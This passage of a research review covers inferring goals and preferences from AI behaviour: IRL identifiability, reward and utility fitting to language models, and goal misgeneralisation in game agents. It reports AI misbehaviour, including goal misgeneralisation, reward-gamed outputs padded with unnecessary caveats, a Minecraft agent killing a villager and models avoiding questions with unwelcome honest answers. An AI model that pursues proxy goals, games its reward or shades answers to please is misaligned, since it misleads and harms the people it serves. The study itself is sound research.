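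Even if a rational mouse and a confused one always behave alike, it matters which one is real to someone who wants to give the mouse what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, for any policy such a helper follows, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. The difference also matters if the planner might change, because a confused mouse will stop going to the cheese if it learns to tell left from right, while a rational one will not.

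Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which goal an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent and literal mice come very close to this minimum, since each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code. The rational and anti-rational mice differ by only two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. Penalising only the complexity of the reward is worse, because the indifferent mouse has the simplest possible reward, zero everywhere.

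Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, so preferring simpler explanations would favour a wrong one. Their argument concerns humans, whose biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A network that steers a mouse through a small grid may have few such biases. The sensible explanation could then be about as short as the degenerate ones, and simplicity would not help choose between them.

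Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from observation. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some of these assumptions. MEG's restriction to soft-optimal agents is one such assumption. It excludes the confused mouse but not the anti-rational one, since β can be negative. Knowing how a network was trained doesn't exclude the anti-rational mouse either, because the training reward depends only on what the mouse does.

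Looking inside an agent might help to distinguish goals that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. But anyone reading the code would still have to be sure that a variable named "cards" represents the cards, and a trained network has no variable names.

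### When the model of the agent's mistakes is wrong

In practice, IRL algorithms have to assume a planner, and the assumption is usually at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong it can be, even with unlimited data, before the inferred reward becomes misleading. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

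Three common models relate an agent's behaviour to its goal. One assumes that the agent is optimal. Another is the maximum causal entropy model, which MEG uses. The third, Boltzmann rationality, is similar but calculates the value of each action as if the agent will make no mistakes afterwards.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of policies right |
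|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking isn't guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong value for how random the agent is |

Errors in the Boltzmann model therefore matter fairly little if the observer only needs to know what the agent would ideally do. They matter much more if the observer needs to know how the agent would choose between two imperfect outcomes. The CliffWorld policies that erred at random meet the Boltzmann condition because they took the best action most often. The maximum causal entropy model has no comparable guarantee, which is consistent with the sharp drop in these policies' MEG after a little randomness was added.

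Under all three models, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse takes a small piece of cheese one step away instead of a large piece four steps away. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the mouse values the large piece at most 1/0.9³, or about 1.4, times as much as the small one. If the mouse's real discount factor is 0.5, it could value the large piece up to eight times as much and still make the same choice. This is a practical problem because, as Skalse and Abate point out, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and the true value is hard to infer from a finished policy.

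A wrong model of how actions change the environment has the same effect. Even if every assumption is correct, an inferred reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies only in the environment where the observer inferred it. The reward remains valid if the mouse starts from a different square, but may not if someone rebuilds the maze.

These standards are strict, since an inferred reward fails if it gets even one optimal policy wrong. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would usually give a nearly correct answer, but they did not analyse this case. Some of the problems disappear if the observer knows what kind of reward to expect. For example, if the agent gets reward for only one transition between states, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best.

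### What an observer can learn by changing the maze

Most early IRL work used data from one fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Amin and Singh asked how much more an observer could learn by designing the environments in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They separated two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity, which remains whatever the observer does, covers harmless changes, such as doubling every reward, and the possibility that the agent gets the same reward everywhere. "Experimental" ambiguity arises because the observer has not yet seen the agent in a situation where two candidate rewards lead to different choices.

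In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls shows that it values y too. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which helps show how much it values each square.

If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, Amin and Singh show how to recover the whole reward function, apart from the representational ambiguity. They assume that the agent is optimal, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer can see what it would do in every state. The procedure has two stages:

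1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the current state is then worth 1 − α.

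One environment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, finding the best state, finding the worst state and resolving all the gambles each take about seven rounds.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. Amin and Singh give a method for experimenters who can use several mazes. It chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and they prove that it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

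This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal. An anti-rational mouse that hates cheese would make the same choices in all of these experiments, and the procedure would lead us to conclude that it loves cheese. A frozen network poses a further difficulty, because it may be close to optimal in mazes like those it trained on but incompetent in the unfamiliar ones that would reveal the most about its goal.

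### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that maximises a utility the observer can measure, using an internal model of the world that the observer can't see. The paper assumes that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

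Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. Some patients then start to take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of patients had before. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that agree on everything in the original environment but make different predictions about these patients:

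| Internal model | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Both models can fit the earlier data because patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure may differ in other ways from those who have it because of a drug. The AI has the same goal with either model, so an unexpected choice after the environment changes is not by itself evidence of an unexpected goal.

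The observer can still sometimes rule out a decision. When the change fixes a variable at a value z and the outcome is either success or failure, the observer knows that the AI will not choose treatment 0 if

P₁(z, success) + P₀(z, failure) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed in the original environment under treatments 1 and 0. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so treatment 0 remains possible. If most patients already had blood pressure z, and treatment 1 usually worked for them while treatment 0 usually failed, the sum could exceed 1. The observer can thus predict more when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Evidence that the agent is grounded in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

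Bellot and colleagues also considered an agent that has learned a proxy for the measured utility. In the example, the observer can infer that the AI expects treatment 1 to be at most 0.4 worse than treatment 0, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. If the AI pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured utility, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90 per cent of the measured successes as successes, the bound loosens to 0.64. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, the bound loosens to 1, which rules nothing out. An observer therefore needs some information about both an agent's goal and its beliefs to predict what it will do in a new environment.

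### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard base their case against objective measurement on several examples, some of which are less of a problem for MEG than others.

The missing cheese and the black hole are minor problems for MEG, because MEG is zero for any outcome that the mouse can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's moves take it to different squares before it falls in. Those moves affect the score only if the utility depends on the route, for example on how soon the mouse falls in. The score can then be above zero, which is correct because the mouse has something to achieve.

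The zero-influence property doesn't help us decide how specifically to describe a goal. Suppose a mouse has only ever come across mozzarella. "Get cheese" and "get mozzarella" then predict the same behaviour and receive the same MEG. Offering the mouse cheddar would distinguish the two goals, but the observer can always add another condition to the goal, such as that the cheese must be for eating today or that no other mouse may have it. Amin and Singh's procedure doesn't solve this, because it infers a reward for each state on the experimenter's list. If the list doesn't distinguish cheddar from mozzarella, the inferred reward won't either.

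This objection holds, but it shows only that a measurement is relative to a list of candidate goals. A safety tester can often accept this limit, because it matters only if the remaining candidates predict different behaviour in the situations the tester cares about. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools, if researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods only in appropriate settings.

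Their example of two mice competing for cheese also holds in part. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. If the rival's policy is fixed, the observer can check whether moving away causes the rival to leave the cheese unguarded. If so, the bluff raises the first mouse's chance of getting the cheese, and an observer who assumes it wants the cheese can predict the move. If the rival is still learning, its response may change between trials, and the observer would also have to model what each mouse expects the other to do.

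## Fitting rewards and preferences to language models

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a state and an action for a language model, since it doesn't move through an environment such as a maze. Some treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Others treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Still others describe two outcomes to the model and record whether it answers "A" or "B".

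The training objective is also less clear than in a maze. A developer first trains the model to predict text and then usually adjusts it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a "reward model" to score responses roughly as people would, then tunes the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers who do the tuning themselves can compare the reward they infer with the one they used, but they have no such reference for a commercial chatbot or for preferences that nobody trained on purpose.

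### Inferring the reward behind a tuned model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tuned two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then fitted a new reward function, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to score non-toxic responses from a tuned model above toxic ones from the original. The fitting procedure penalised the function more heavily when a toxic response scored higher.

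The inferred reward correctly classified 84 per cent of 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. This was slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the original reward, so the inferred reward can't be an exact copy of it. The test shows that IRL produced a good toxicity detector, but it is weaker evidence about what the tuned model pursues.

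Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to tune the original models again. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent under the original reward. The original tuning had barely changed the larger model, so the similar result for that model is only weak evidence that the inferred reward matches the original.

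Different reward functions fitted the smaller model about equally well. Fitting it for 60 rounds produced 60 reward functions, and Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.80. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large rewards. They consider this a strength because a developer can pick whichever version suits the task. That is reasonable for someone who needs a reward to train with, but the eight functions could imply different trade-offs between avoiding toxicity and gaining some other benefit, and the data don't show which of them, if any, describes the model.

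Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL to make this ambiguity explicit. They studied models of up to 8 billion weights and supplied the evidence in five batches. The distribution over possible rewards narrowed with each batch. When they tuned a model on the average of the possible rewards after the first batch, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from the later batches reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward did. Helpfulness was harder to capture, and the inferred reward ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly. The narrowing shows that the data rule out most weightings of the features the researchers chose, but the model's goal may depend on something those features don't express. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the possibilities further by concentrating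 on the pairs that an inferred reward ranks wrongly.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match between an inferred reward and a known one. Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on five different reward models. They then trained a separate network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set in which the others came from the original model, and used the network's scores as the inferred reward. The inferred reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. When they tuned a fresh copy on the inferred reward, a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses to those of the first tuned model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference.

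The method relies on a relation between the two models' probabilities. If tuning maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, then

R(x, y) = k·log( π_tuned(y | x) / π_original(y | x) ) + c(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, k sets the strength of the penalty, and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. If tuning raises the probability of an apology from 1 to 8 per cent and leaves that of a joke unchanged, the apology's reward exceeds the joke's by k·log 8, or about 2.1k.

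One can write down such a reward for almost any pair of models, even if the second is a randomly altered copy of the first, so a good fit is no evidence that a model has a goal. The correlations with the true rewards are more informative because the fitted network never had access to those rewards. They show that the change in behaviour preserves most of the training reward's ranking. They do not show whether the tuned model contains anything like that reward, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could produce the same behaviour.

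The inferred reward can still be useful to an auditor. Beigi and colleagues split it into simpler features and looked for ones that were unusually active in responses that scored well without being good. In a model whose reward favoured length, they found 22 such features and grouped them into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. However, they typically needed 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to find these features, so the method is less suited to finding a goal that nobody suspects.

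### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for preferences that developers had not deliberately trained. They described two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which it would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

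They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As an example, suppose a model chooses between a car, a kayak and a parrot, and set every variance to ½ so that the denominator is 1.

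| Choice | Share of answers | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Car over kayak | 84% | 1.0 |
| Kayak over parrot | 69% | 0.5 |
| Car over parrot | 93% | 1.5 |

Only differences in utility matter, so the parrot's utility can be set to 0. The first two rows then give the kayak a utility of 0.5 and the car 1.5, which predicts the third row exactly. If the model instead picked the car over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot and the parrot over the car, each 84 per cent of the time, the best fit would give all three the same utility and predict a 50 per cent split for every pair. A utility function can't describe these choices, even though each one looks like a clear preference on its own.

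Three choices are too few to test the full model, which also fits a variance for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes and asked 23 language models to choose between the two outcomes in a sample of the 124,750 possible pairs. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average.

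The language models' answers therefore fit a stable ranking. But a system can have a stable ranking without having a goal. For example, a program that always picked the longer of two sentences would also never produce a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues ran further tests that such a program would probably fail. One compared the utility of a gamble with the average utility of its possible results. These should match for an agent that maximises expected utility, and they were closer in larger models. Another test used 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation makes a good or bad ending more likely. Larger models valued the starting situations more nearly in proportion to the value of their likely endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced the chance of promotion. The result suggests that the models' answers reflect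 what they have learned about causes and effects, but that the models don't readily apply the same ranking to an unfamiliar world.

In a third test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to another kind of question, but not that the models would act on it, because the choices were hypothetical.

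The study's best-known result is that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues estimated such rates by fitting a curve, a·ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two curves have the same slope a and differ in height by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), so when a is small, a small difference in height gives a large ratio of lives. The ten-to-one rate summarises many answers, and on its own it is weak evidence about what the model would do if lives depended on its choice.

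### Wording, order and the chance to abstain

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The rankings remained strongly correlated across all these changes.

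Option order had more effect. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When the amount was $10,000, GPT-4o took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it took the car. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

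This explains choices between outcomes of similar value well, but some models favour one position much more generally. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models on choices between tasks and found that more capable models produced fewer cycles. They then left out models that, other things being equal, favoured one position at least 76 per cent of the time. For choices between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only slightly, from −0.67 to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models because they regard choices that depend on position as incoherent, whatever the cause. On either interpretation, when the order of the options determines a model's choice, the model is not pursuing one option over the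 other.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) varies the response format. It compares how models rank values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in specific scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions made the two rankings agree much better, presumably by removing weak preferences. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios, many models consistently answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to about zero or below. Part of the ranking from forced choices may therefore come from the requirement to choose. Averaging over option order doesn't fully fix this, because "depends" can mean that the description leaves out something important rather than that the model is indifferent.

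### Whether choices predict action

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. In one case, the researchers asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told the model that it controlled the trolley. Wang and colleagues object that both questions are hypothetical, so neither reveals a preference in the economists' sense.

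The researchers instead made each model perform the task it chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it with twice as many items. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. They almost always chose questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of essay models write when they can choose any subject.

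These choices determine what the model writes next, but they are ambiguous evidence of goals. A model might choose the essay questions because it has a goal of writing such essays, or because it tends to select text that resembles its usual output. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome would motivate a model to work for it. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model in the prompt that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison paired an outcome the model had ranked high with one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome each piece was written for.

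| What the researchers compared | How often the first won | Clear effect, out of 28 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could evidently produce better work, and the judges could recognise it, but the promised outcome made no reliable difference. This may be because the models did not believe in the sponsor, but they were not ignoring the promise altogether. When the competition was to fund something harmful, they produced worse work than when the prompt named no cause, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices should not be taken as evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it in other settings.

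Preferences may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared language models' results on 15 standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources. In each game, a player could care about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The researchers fitted these concerns together with habits such as short-sightedness and repeating the last move, so that poor planning would not be mistaken for selfishness. Results on the standard tests did not consistently predict play, but the preferences and habits fitted to one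 game helped predict choices in the others. The patterns that carried over between games may include habits of play as well as preferences.

A model's decisions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences, as they did for the medical AI that Bellot and colleagues imagined. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model puts the probability at 20 per cent and diagnoses the disease. If it is minimising expected loss, it must count a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. At a probability of 50 per cent, the same decision would show only that it counts a missed case as at least as bad as a false alarm.

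Yamin and colleagues fitted these costs to decisions by GPT-5 and other models on four medical problems. The decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with a single set of costs. All the models had difficulty describing the costs that best explained their decisions, and adopting different costs when told to. An auditor who asked a model for its priorities would therefore often get the wrong answer. The fitted costs also helped predict how much changing a model's priorities would improve its decisions, so they are informative beyond the decisions they were fitted to. However, they describe one kind of decision and may not apply to anything else the model does.

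### What would justify attributing a desire

Under Dennett's interpretationism, a chatbot could count as having desires based on its behaviour alone, whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence of internal representations, since probes could predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations, and did so better in larger models. But a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The evidence about dispositions to act is mixed. If a model wanted a high-ranked outcome, we would expect the desire to show in its work as well as in its answers about what it wants, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment it didn't show in the work. Their results fit better with a desire to follow instructions and avoid helping with harmful projects,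 which would explain why models responded to appeals for effort and did poorer work for harmful causes.

A fitted utility function may describe a character the model has adopted rather than the model itself. Abels and colleagues told models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, and the preferences inferred from their play broadly followed these instructions. The same weights could therefore yield a different utility function under another instruction.

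## Moving the goal: game agents in changed environments

In training, an agent's intended goal often coincides with a proxy, a different goal that would earn the same reward. An experimenter can build an environment where the two goals require different actions and see which goal the agent follows.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in networks trained by reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes this from a loss of skill, as when an agent fails because someone has changed the contrast of its input image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains the idea with one of the paper's demonstrations, in which the experimenters moved a coin.

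### The moved coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent earned a reward only for reaching it.

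They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

To see why we could not have learned this from the training levels alone, suppose the agent seeks either the coin or the right-hand end of the level and makes the best move for its goal with probability 0.9. In the changed level, the coin sits on a ledge halfway along.

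| Level | What the agent does | Probability if it seeks the coin | Probability if it seeks the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Changed | Runs past the ledge | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Changed | Jumps up to the coin | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Watching the agent on more training levels doesn't change the odds between the two goals, because both predict the same actions there. Fitting a reward function to those levels can't help for the same reason. Each time the agent runs past a ledge, the odds that its goal is the right-hand end increase by a factor of nine, so three such runs increase them by a factor of 729.

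An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so experimenters need to know how often this happens by chance. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that beat a baseline by 3.63 per cent, and suggests that the agent may simply have been good at avoiding monsters and lava.

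Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Adam Shimi put the reduction at about two-thirds in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the experiments. He also noticed that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often, and wondered whether they had learned that running right was not enough, but not how to do anything harder. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

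### Corners, keys and colours

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. This is better evidence of a goal than running right in CoinRun, because the route to a corner of a maze often includes moves down or left. The behavior was also harder to correct. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

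In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, with a reward for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still took detours to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

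In the last test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between two unfamiliar objects, a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to follow colour or shape, since training did not distinguish between them.

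### Longer games, bad examples and a language model

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more strictly. The agent's behaviour must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They count it as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. The capability requirement excludes an agent that pursues the proxy because the intended task has become too difficult. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

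In one of their games, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it and destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games. The experimenters changed only the length of the game, and the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters.

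In a second case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, it could learn the order by following a partner that knew it. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed the new partner anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it received its falling reward as an input and had not been designed to show this failure.

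The third case is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could equally describe the behavior as copying the form of the examples, which all began with a question. Their definition covers both descriptions, so this case is weak evidence that the model was pursuing anything.

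Shah et al. (2022) are more cautious about calling InstructGPT an example of goal misgeneralisation. The model was tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It might have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the model was doing what it had been trained to do. Researchers therefore need to know what the training actually rewarded before they can diagnose goal misgeneralisation.

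### Goals, habits and mistaken perception

The coin agent's behaviour has at least three possible explanations. It may seek the right-hand end of the level. It may have habits, such as running right and jumping over whatever is in front of it. Or it may seek coins but recognise them only beside a wall, where they always were in training, and so head for the end, where it expects to find one. Further changes to the level would distinguish between these explanations.

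| Changed level | Seeks the right-hand end | Runs right and jumps out of habit | Seeks coins but recognises them only beside a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the open, halfway along | Runs past | Runs past | Runs past |
| Coin beside a wall, halfway along | Runs past | Runs past | Takes the coin |
| Route to the end first leads left | Goes left, then right | Gets stuck | Goes left, then right |

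None of the three agents would respond to a coin in the open, so placing one there does not distinguish them, and neither does making it invisible.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a clear example of a habit. The agent's policy is a decision tree that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava always in the same place. Reading the tree showed that the agent had learned a routine for that one layout, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it would not qualify under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agent did not competently pursue a different goal.

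Langosco and colleagues tried to formalise the distinction between goals and habits using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. In a 20 × 20 grid, they generated paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The comparison assigned these paths a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and assigned 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test worked as intended on these artificial paths, but the researchers did not apply it to the coin agent and note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

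Mistaken perception seems to explain the preference for yellow gems. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simpler maze, where training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which made it possible to train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and which channel they used was arbitrary. A different random seed in otherwise identical training could change which object an agent preferred. An agent that chose the gem had found one of several ways to recognise its target, but an observer who saw only that agent might conclude that it valued yellow things.

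*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports a similar problem in Minecraft, with an agent that is supposed to chop wood. When the researchers made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, the agent attacked and often killed him. The paper classes this as goal misgeneralisation, but also reports that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. If so, its goal had not changed. This affects the remedy, since an agent that can't tell villagers from trees needs better perception.

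### Inside the coin agent

*Understanding RL Vision* examined the activations of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. The network chose actions and estimated its chance of completing the level. The researchers traced which parts of the image raised or lowered this estimate, and found groups of activations that responded to coins, enemies, saws and left-facing walls. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the estimate from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin.

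To check that the network used these activations, the researchers edited its weights to make it blind to saws. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and the edit did not affect its other abilities. When they made the saws invisible, it lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect saws. The same edit for coins would help show whether recognising a coin affects what the agent does.

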